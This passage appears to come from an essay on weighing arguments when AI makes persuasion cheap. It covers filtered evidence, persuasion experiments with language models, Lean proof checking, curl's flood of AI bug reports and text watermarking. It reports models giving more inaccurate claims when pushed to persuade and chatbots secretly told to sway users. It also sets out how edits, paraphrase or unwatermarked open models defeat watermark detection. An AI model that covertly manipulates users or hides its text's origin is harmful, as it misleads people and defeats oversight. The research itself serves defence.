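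The blue stamp is still evidence of a diamond, even when a hired arguer points it out. How much it should count depends on what the arguer left out, a problem that Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates with a biased coin. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky observes that the chance of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose what to report. Three possible rules give these results:

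| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three tosses in advance and reported whatever they showed | 8 | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 1.42 | 59% |
| Reports every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, the speaker's silence about the other seven tosses means they were all tails. The advocate follows the middle rule, and the size of the pool matters as it did for Milgrom's salesman. With thirty tosses instead of ten, either coin will almost always produce at least three heads, so the report leaves the listener at 50 percent. AI in effect gives advocates more tosses by letting them search far more studies, statistics and anecdotes for the few that fit. The resulting case may be nearly worthless as evidence even if every fact in it is true.

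The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that a convincing case is still some evidence even if its author chose the conclusion first, because an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case for many false claims. The first row of the earlier table assumes this. The objection still holds in the second row, where the ratio remains above one, but the evidence there is very weak because AI has greatly increased an ordinary arguer's resources.

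### Refusing to be argued into things

If a convincing argument is such weak evidence, a reader might reasonably stop listening to arguments. Scott Alexander defends a version of this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit.

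Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone presents him with a brilliant argument for a different account of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind. He defends this as sound Bayesian reasoning because, if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way".

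Reading incompatible crank theories can show a reader how far to trust her own sense of conviction. If five such theories all look proved to her, at least four of the proofs are bad, and her conviction is a poor guide on that subject. This test used to require reading many books. Now she can ask a model for the best case for each of several incompatible answers and count how many would have convinced her if she had read them alone.

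A reader who follows this policy and ignores every argument also misses the true conclusions. In the illustrative example, before AI, she would have passed up 16 true claims that deserved a 50 percent chance. Alexander accepts this. He thinks people who lack his helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. He limits the policy to fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and trusts his own reason elsewhere. If readers ignore every argument, writers also have no reason to argue carefully, and both sides end up in the babbling equilibrium of cheap talk.

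Refusal is also easy to apply selectively. Yudkowsky warned against treating "my opponent is a clever arguer" as an answer to any unwelcome conclusion. If the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. *Can arguments change minds?* (Dutilh Novaes, 2023) describes how people protect firmly held beliefs by ignoring contrary evidence, explaining it away or discrediting its source. "An AI probably wrote that" is a new way to discredit a source, and people can say it about almost anything. Readers can test themselves by asking whether they would discount a similar argument as heavily if it supported something they already believed.

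### What makes AI persuasive

How much readers need to discount a well-made argument depends partly on how AI persuades people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them of it, and rated it again. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and the effect of a conversation with the same model was about 41 percent larger.

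Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. It also worked better than telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The more successful strategies produced more checkable factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points.

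Across all the experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

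The false claims seem to be a by-product of the search for more facts rather than the reason it persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it did not become more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no detectable extra effect once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

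If persuasion depends on the supply of facts, AI should out-persuade even the best human speakers, and it did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could earn cash prizes. In text conversations with members of the public, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than the debaters did.

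AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to similar message lengths and delays. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With them, the estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims.

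A correlation across 13 groups can't prove that the number of claims is the cause, and the limits changed the pace of the conversation as well as its content. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons claims might persuade: each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener, or listeners might take the number as a sign of a strong case. That last inference was sensible before AI, because someone who could produce thirty relevant facts in conversation had probably studied the subject, just as someone who wrote a tailored proposal had probably read the job post. It is less reliable now that a model can produce thirty facts for either side.

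Listeners did not catch the errors. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Other experiments qualify these results. Chen, Kalla and Le tested the same instruction to provide facts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and found that its effect depends on the model. In their first experiment, it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, reducing the share of people it won over from 17 to 13 percentage points, and helped three other models slightly at most. Facts also seem to change beliefs more than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations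 with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting people to sign, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

Most of the change in opinion also fades. When participants in the debater study rated the issues again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

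The design of these experiments bears on the likelihood ratio because the experimenters chose which side the AI would take, regardless of the evidence. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, each model argued for a higher minimum wage with people who opposed it and against one with people who supported it, and the models persuaded both groups. A participant who treated the mere existence of a good case as evidence would therefore have been mistaken, because the other half of the participants were reading a good case for the opposite view. However, reasonable people disagree about the minimum wage, so this doesn't show that AI can make a good case for nine in ten plain falsehoods.

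### Eight weeks of hints and one conversation

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation, and most were paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and enrolled 3,160 American voters. After a month of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

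Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had voted on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden chatbots seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. They mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But the shortage of chances explains only part of the gap. The instruction still raised the share of participants who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, five times what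 Velez and colleagues found.

The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may have faded, since Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a passing mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who had an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of encountering an argument was 0.14, still well below 0.36. This is only suggestive because these participants may differ from the rest.

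A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but users would probably notice. Even with these restrained instructions, participants were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could go further, for example by training a model specifically to persuade.

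Dutilh Novaes offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results by dividing persuasion by argument into stages. A source must first get a person's attention, then the person must choose to engage with it over other sources, and only then do they consider what it says. Experiments that pay people to discuss an issue take them straight to the last stage, where AI is very effective. In ordinary life, most arguments fail at an earlier stage. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

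This should reassure people who worry about casual chatbot users more than it reassures people who run a channel. Officials who have to read every submission and reviewers who have to score every grant application have already passed the first two stages, because their job requires attention. The effect of the open conversation is the better guide for them.

### What human vigilance can and can't stop

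Psychologists had reasons to expect that hidden persuasion would have little effect. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, argues that they therefore have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, develops the idea in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), arguing that people reject a message that clashes with their beliefs unless its source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. He concludes that this makes them largely immune to mass persuasion.

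Both of Velez and colleagues' results fit this theory. A passing remark from a chatbot gave people little reason to abandon their view, whereas a sustained argument gave them more. But the theory also allows good arguments to persuade people, and AI can produce these easily. Mercier believes that people who yield to good arguments are usually right to do so. That requires them to recognise a good argument, and listeners in the debater study couldn't tell which of the debater's supporting claims were false. People can judge whether a statistic would support a conclusion without knowing whether the statistic is real.

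Not everyone shares Mercier's optimism, even when the persuaders are human. A *Book Review* of his *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog Traditions of Conflict agrees that people resist new ideas by default but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested manipulation works. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) maintains that vigilance also affects speakers, who are honest largely because their hearers are on guard. If so, readers who stop examining the facts in AI-written arguments will give senders less reason to get those facts right.

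### Reading a case that anyone could have made

A reader who has heard only one side should look for the best opposing case before changing her mind. Yudkowsky compares this to a trial, in which either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Getting an opposing case used to require someone to argue it, but now a reader can get one from a model in seconds.

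The listener should ask for more than each side's best points. Suppose the biased coin lands heads in seven of ten flips, and one advocate reports three heads while the other reports three tails. She learns nothing about the bias, because a coin that favours heads and a coin that favours tails are equally likely to supply three of each. If both advocates have to report every flip, she learns there were seven heads and three tails, and the chance that the coin favours heads rises to 94 percent. With a real argument, she can ask each side to answer the other's strongest points and see which ones it can't answer.

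This method has limits. Yudkowsky notes that many questions have more than two sides, and two advocates may both miss the right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies can also decide which positions their models will argue for. A weak opposing case may therefore reflect a company's policy rather than the merits of that side, so asking a second model is worthwhile.

The reader should also ask whether the sender chose the conclusion before looking at the evidence, and whether the sender would have made a similar argument if the evidence had been different. A consultant hired by a developer to support a planning application would have supported it whatever the evidence showed, so the reader should weigh only the particular facts in the report and allow for what it leaves out. To get something closer to what a curious inquirer would write, the reader can put the open question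 to a model herself, without revealing which answer the sender prefers.

A reader who knows what kind of sender she is dealing with can compare the argument with what she would expect from that sender. *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma*, on the economics site Econlib, recommends asking whether the evidence in an article is stronger or weaker than expected, and lowering one's belief if it is weaker. Suppose a software supplier with a large budget and the best AI tools sends a long case for the security of its product, and the most specific fact in it is a five-year-old award. The reader should think the product less secure than she did before, because the supplier would almost certainly have found better evidence if there were any.

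Facts in an argument deserve weight in proportion to how well the reader can check them. The more premises a conclusion depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Claims in the 2025 experiments were 81 percent accurate on average, and at that rate the chance that five independent premises are all accurate is 35 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate 70 percent accuracy for the most persuasive settings, which lowers the chance to 17 percent. If the reader checks two of the five premises and finds them correct, the chances rise to 53 and 34 percent.

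Nobody will check 37 claims, so the reader should identify the few that the conclusion depends on and check those, either by looking them up or by questioning the sender. Someone who runs a channel can require senders in advance to keep their statements short and list their main premises separately. A length limit would also remove much of the advantage that AI gets from volume, though a short AI message can still be as persuasive as a coached debater. Labeling messages as AI-written would probably help less, because such labels have not so far been found to make messages less persuasive.

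A reader who can follow every step of a calculation doesn't need to know who wrote it or why. Dutilh Novaes cites research showing that group discussion reliably leads people towards the truth on problems with one demonstrable answer, as in mathematics or logic, but finds no conclusive evidence that it does so on questions of value and judgment. Most policy arguments involve both kinds of question. A case for a new bypass may contain a traffic forecast that an engineer can recalculate and a claim that the town will be a better place to live. If the forecast is right, it should persuade the reader as much as it would have before AI. If she can't check anything else in the case, the eloquence of the rest should barely change her view.

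## Checking the claim, or questioning the person who makes it

Recalculating a traffic forecast takes an engineer's time, and engineers have more claims to check now that persuasive text is so easy to produce. A reader can therefore sort claims by how much work they take to check.

| Claim | What the receiver does | What the receiver still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a formal proof | Runs a proof checker and reads the statement | That the checker is sound |
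| A result with published data and code | Runs the code again | That the data are real and the method is right |
| A fault in a program, with a script that triggers it | Runs the script | That the fault matters |
| A report with 200 references | Looks up a random sample | The references outside the sample |
| A promise, a motive or a forecast for 2040 | Nothing yet | Everything |

A receiver can often make a claim easier to check by asking for a different kind of message, such as a script instead of a description. If the receiver asks every sender for the same thing, a refusal is also informative, as it was with Milgrom's salesman. For promises and motives, the receiver has to rely instead on the sender's record and on what the sender stands to lose.

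### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a program can check every step. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a statement called VP ≠ VNP, with a version in Lean. The statement concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both are enormous sums. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but the permanent has none, and the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow calls VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the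 year".

Someone who distrusts both companies and can't follow either argument can still run Lean on the files. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the same month has 17 million lines, but nobody has to read them to believe the result.

Lean confirms only that the proof is valid for the formal statement, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the sender's claim. That takes much less work than checking the proof. Few people could audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its statement is short, as *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out.

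People can still get this small job wrong. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Terence Tao (2026) describes an inequality that an AI coding tool had translated into Lean for a project he was working on. The inequality contained the term n^(3/2), but Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n. AlphaProof, an AI prover, quickly proved this unintended inequality. Tao thinks he was probably at fault for not reviewing the translation carefully enough when it "looked" right. He adds that a person might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove, and that a later stage of the project would have exposed the error anyway. Testing n = 4 would also have exposed it, since the intended term is 8 and the term in the file was 4.

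Such mismatches may be common when a machine writes both the statement and the proof. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a test of the AI prover Aristotle on 823 textbook problems. Aristotle produced a complete, machine-checked proof for 97.6 percent of them, but only 67.3 percent of the formal statements were right. One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number in exactly one way, and Aristotle proved only that they can weigh it. The write-up promotes a competing tool, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

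A receiver can reduce the risk by fixing the formal statement before anyone submits a proof. Jason Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, recommends publishing these statements as "challenge files" for open problems, but warns that the people who write the files can also get the statement wrong.

The checker can be faulty too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes finding two ways to run the same text operation in Lean that gave different answers. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the firm could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. A developer proposed a fix about 90 minutes after the firm reported the problem. Commenters on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) disagree about how much such bugs matter. One thinks that people find them only by searching for them, and that a misstated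 theorem is therefore a more likely failure. Another suspects that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents would search for them. A receiver who shares that suspicion can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

Data analysis can come close to this standard. Hasani Balyani and colleagues, who tested language models in the cheap-talk game, released all 39,569 messages and the code that generates every table. They disclose that AI helped to write the code and draft the text, and argue that the disclosure does them no harm because "none of its claims ask to be taken on trust". But re-running code can't show that it measures the right thing. Their original analysis treated "Interval 7" as the number 7 and put it on the same scale as a report of 0.51, so GPT-5.5 appeared to distinguish only two intervals, when 80 percent of its messages in that condition stated the correct seven-interval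 scheme. Anyone who re-ran the code would have got the same wrong answer. The researchers caught the mistake by scoring the raw messages directly.

### Checking ten references out of two hundred

Most documents aren't written for a machine to check, but a reader can check part of one. If a share p of a report's references are invented, the chance that k random checks find none of them is

(1 − p)^k.

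If a fifth are invented, ten checks miss them all about 11 percent of the time.

| Share of references invented | Chance that ten checks find none | Checks needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Checking ten references works about as well on a list of 2,000 as on a list of 200, so a sender who pads the list with AI doesn't add to the reader's work. The result is also evidence about the author. Suppose half of all reports come from careful authors and contain no invented references, while the other half come from careless authors and a fifth of their references are invented. A report that passes all ten checks then has a 90 percent chance of coming from a careful author.

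The reader has to draw the sample at random, after the author has submitted the final text. An author who expects readers to look up only the first few references needs only those to be real. Random checks are better at finding common faults than at finding a single fault that undermines the conclusion. If the conclusion rests on one study out of 200, ten random checks have a 5 percent chance of including it, so the reader should always look up that study. Software can often establish whether every reference exists, so the reader can use the ten checks to see whether the references support what the author says.

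### When checking costs more than producing

Sampling doesn't work when any single message might be the important one, as with the reports software security teams receive. For more than six years, the developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and is part of macOS and many other products, ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. It produced about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, according to The Stack. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said seven experienced maintainers assessed the reports.

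Language models then made it easy to write a plausible report without finding a flaw. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve reports through the HackerOne platform, and its team confirmed none of them. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (20 December 2025) that he seemed to have done nothing but handle security reports. In the following week's letter, he mentioned a 736-line report and claims that took substantial time to debunk.

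LWN, a Linux news site, describes several simple ways Stenberg tried to screen the reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but it was easy to lie, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. In March it went back to taking reports on HackerOne, without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

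The worthless reports then largely stopped, but the work increased. By April, the team was receiving about twice as many submissions as in 2025, almost all of them made with AI (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). It confirmed 15 to 16 percent as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Ending the rewards may have deterred people who only wanted money. Better models probably helped too, since developers from more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

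Accurate reports can overwhelm a team as easily as false ones. If a report takes three hours to assess and 15 percent are real, the team needs 20 hours to find each vulnerability, however often reports arrive. But its total workload grows with the number of reports. Three a week take nine hours, and one a day takes 21 hours a week. By May curl was getting more than one a day, Stenberg wrote in a post that Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. A fee or deposit might deter worthless reports, but it wouldn't reduce the number of good ones.

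The curl maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that they found the break a great relief and saw almost no downside, though he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited. Since late October the team has handled less serious reports in public so that outsiders can help assess them.

Many vulnerability reports now include a reproducer, a script that triggers the fault. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's job and now takes "a prompt or two". In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. The maintainers found that 41 were real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities. One report had its issue backwards, and the change proposed in it would have created the weakness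 it described. A script can show that a fault exists, but someone who knows how people use curl has to decide whether it matters. The team can't simply ignore AI findings, because an Anthropic researcher using the same service had already found one of curl's worst flaws in years.

Peer review has a similar imbalance. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan lists both submitting and reviewing papers among fifty activities that AI has made easier. Mathematics provides an extreme case. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems, which took about three hours of computing each, on average, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana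 Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI and spent nearly all her time for several weeks working through it with other specialists.

That proof came with a Lean certificate, so the specialists could concentrate on understanding it. Some of the other papers had no certificate, and a sign error led to the retraction of a partial result on the Hodge conjecture. Ordinary reviewers seldom have a certificate or several weeks to check a paper. A journal could save them time by asking authors for formal proofs, or for data and code, before sending a paper out for review.

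### Questions the sender can't foresee

A receiver who can't check a claim may still be able to test whether the person making it knows what they claim to know. For example, a colour-blind woman can't see that one ball is red and another green, but she can test a friend who says so. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell whether she swapped them, but if the balls are identical, he can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. His chance of guessing right seven times in a row is 1 in 128.

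Cryptographers call such a test an interactive proof. To explain why interaction helps, Wojtowicz and DeDeo quote a founding paper's point that a written proof has to answer all possible questions in advance. An interviewer can choose each question after hearing the last answer, so the candidate can't prepare only for the questions that will be asked.

Seven questions are enough to tell an expert from a bluffer who guesses right half the time, if the expert never makes a mistake. But an expert who answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time would get all seven right only 48 percent of the time. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, 96 percent of such experts would pass, compared with 0.6 percent of bluffers. The questions also have to be independent, because twenty questions that a bluffer can answer from one memorised article are no better a test than one.

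The test doesn't work if the candidate can consult AI. If AI raises a bluffer's chance of answering each question correctly from 50 to 95 percent, he passes all seven about 70 percent of the time, and a pass becomes very weak evidence. The test therefore fails when it is taken at home or conducted by email. A video call is only slightly better, because the candidate can read answers from a second screen, and a tight time limit doesn't help much against a model that replies in seconds.

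The safest format is an in-person conversation without devices. Computational Complexity reports that a group of theoretical computer scientists recommends something similar for academic hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly, for instance in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard. Candidates may use AI to prepare, because someone who can then answer unpredictable questions unaided has learned the material. Moshkovitz studied the Unique Games proof partly with AI, then explained it to other specialists at a whiteboard.

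If the receiver can't stop the sender from using AI, she can ask about facts that no model has. Suppose a source claims to have attended a private meeting, and a reporter has the minutes. She can ask him who arrived late. A model can invent a plausible answer, but it probably won't match the minutes. A matching answer shows that the source was there, or at least talked to someone who was, but not that he is an expert. If people will use AI in the job anyway, an employer can let candidates use it and see what they add, perhaps by asking them to find the errors in an AI-written draft.

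Asking someone twenty questions at three minutes each takes an hour, so an organisation can question a shortlist but not ten thousand applicants. Live questioning also puts people at a disadvantage if they are nervous or less fluent in the language. Even if the answers show that someone knows the subject, they don't prove that the person is sincere.

### Letting AI do the reading

An organisation with ten thousand submissions may want AI to read them. Fortnow thinks AI would read job candidates' statements and papers more thoroughly than hiring committees do, though he expects departments to be uneasy about using it. But an AI's assessment is itself a message, and the organisation has to decide how much to believe it.

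One risk is that the AI serves someone else's interests, as a shop's assistant does when it recommends the shop's products. Hasani Balyani and colleagues designed their June 2026 benchmark with such advisers in mind. The models usually added their bias to the true number, so their messages still conveyed most of the information. On a scale from 0 for useless messages to 1 for complete information, the messages scored 0.82 at the largest bias, 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

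Even a user who took the inflated numbers at face value would have an average squared error of only about 0.014 at that bias, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium. But this depends on the models exaggerating by a modest, constant amount. The strongest model could also be vague in the way the theory predicts. When the prompt stated the right number of intervals, 84 to 99 percent of its messages named a correct interval. A company could train its adviser to be vague in this way, or to exaggerate more. A user who sees only one recommendation and doesn't know the adviser's bias can't correct for it.

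An AI reader with no conflict of interest can still have poor judgment. Anthropic's scanner sent curl reports that were mostly right about the faults but wrong about how much they mattered. Stenberg writes that AI is still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability and at rating a vulnerability's severity, though he adds that human reporters have the same trouble. An organisation that wants AI to pick out the most important submissions needs it to make the same kind of judgment.

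An organisation can still use AI to read submissions if it asks questions whose answers a person can check quickly. For example, if staff ask which lines of a proposal's budget contradict its timetable, they can look up the lines the AI lists in a minute. They can't check an answer to "Is this proposal good?" without judging the whole proposal themselves. Staff can also plant known errors in a few submissions and count how many the AI finds.

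If the AI rejects submissions by itself, staff should re-read a random sample of the rejections, including some from senders who write unusually. By the same sampling formula, if one in twenty rejections were wrong, 59 random checks would find at least one mistake 95 percent of the time. Staff should also re-read a sample of accepted submissions, because senders can run the same model themselves and revise their text until the model accepts it.

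## Establishing where a message comes from

A reader who can't check a message's claims may still be able to find out where it came from. Suppose a local newspaper receives an email in the name of a hospital doctor, saying that the town's water is making patients ill. The editor might ask whether a machine wrote the email, whether the doctor sent it and, if forty similar emails follow, whether forty different people sent them. The answers are independent, because the doctor may have had a chatbot write up her notes, and an impostor may have typed every word. Each question therefore requires a different kind of evidence about the message's origin, or provenance.

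### Hiding a pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and". The next word might be "overcast" or "grey", and readers seldom care which. A company can use thousands of such choices to embed a statistical watermark, a pattern readers can't see but anyone with a secret key can detect.

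*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple way to watermark a model's text. Before the model chooses each token, the software combines a key with the preceding tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. The lists change at every step, so the method favours no word overall.

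To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With lists of equal size, a person who has never seen the key will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200. If the text has 130, the score is 30 divided by the square root of 50, or about 4.2. Chance produces a score that high about once in 90,000 texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which corresponds to about three false alarms in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the real rate can be higher because the formula is an approximation. For example, if a text repeats a phrase, the score may count the same coincidence several times.

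The watermark is easier to detect when the model has more freedom in choosing words. Suppose the software adds 2 to the score of every green token. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50 to 88 percent. But if a red word, such as the second half of a famous title, had a 99.9 percent chance, it keeps a chance of at least 99.3 percent. The text stays accurate, but that word carries almost no mark. If 65 percent of a text's tokens are green, about 180 tokens are enough for a detection score of 4. If only 55 percent are green, because the subject leaves little choice of words, it takes 1,600.

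Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, watermarks text without raising any word's overall probability. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and picks one through a knockout tournament, with the key and the preceding tokens deciding each match. Anthropic, which uses a version of this method, compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows about pi can tell afterwards that it was used. Google DeepMind watermarked the answers given to some of its chatbot's users, and their ratings did not differ significantly from other users' ratings.

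### What happens when someone edits the text

Replacing a word removes its mark and can also spoil the marks on the words after it, because the detector uses the preceding tokens to rebuild the lists. The earlier text had 130 green tokens. If someone replaces a random quarter of all its tokens, the chance that a detector set to flag 1 percent of human texts will still catch it depends on how many preceding tokens the rule uses.

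| What happened to the 200-token text | Green tokens expected | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 130 | 98% |
| A quarter replaced, lists never change | 122 or 123 | 81% |
| A quarter replaced, lists depend on one preceding token | 117 | 52% |
| A quarter replaced, lists depend on four preceding tokens | 107 | 9% |
| Everything replaced | 100 | 1% |

In the fourth row, a token keeps its mark only if it and the four tokens before it are unchanged, which happens 24 percent of the time. Fixed lists withstand editing better. With a fixed list, each edit changes the score by only a limited amount, according to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), so evading detection takes more edits in a longer text. But an outsider can learn a fixed list more easily, by counting which words a model overuses in a large enough sample of its output.

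OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026, and its test results follow the same pattern. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, with a target false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where writers have less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 percent.

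OpenAI found that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) proves that some older methods can survive heavier human editing than textGrain can. The result concerns very long texts, so it is only a rough guide to ordinary ones. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the uncertainty about each word is a tenth of its usual level, textGrain would need about 10 percent of the marked positions to survive, and the older methods about 3 percent.

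Asking another model to rewrite the text is easier than editing it by hand. According to a post on Adobe's customer forum, later work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a watermark can survive paraphrase, but that the detector may then need much more text. People may also have text rewritten without meaning to cheat. For example, an office might draft a report with one company's model and then have another company's model put it into the house style.

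Someone who wants to avoid a watermark can also use a model without one. These watermarks are part of the software that picks the tokens, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it with different software. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the same open model with and without SynthID-Text.

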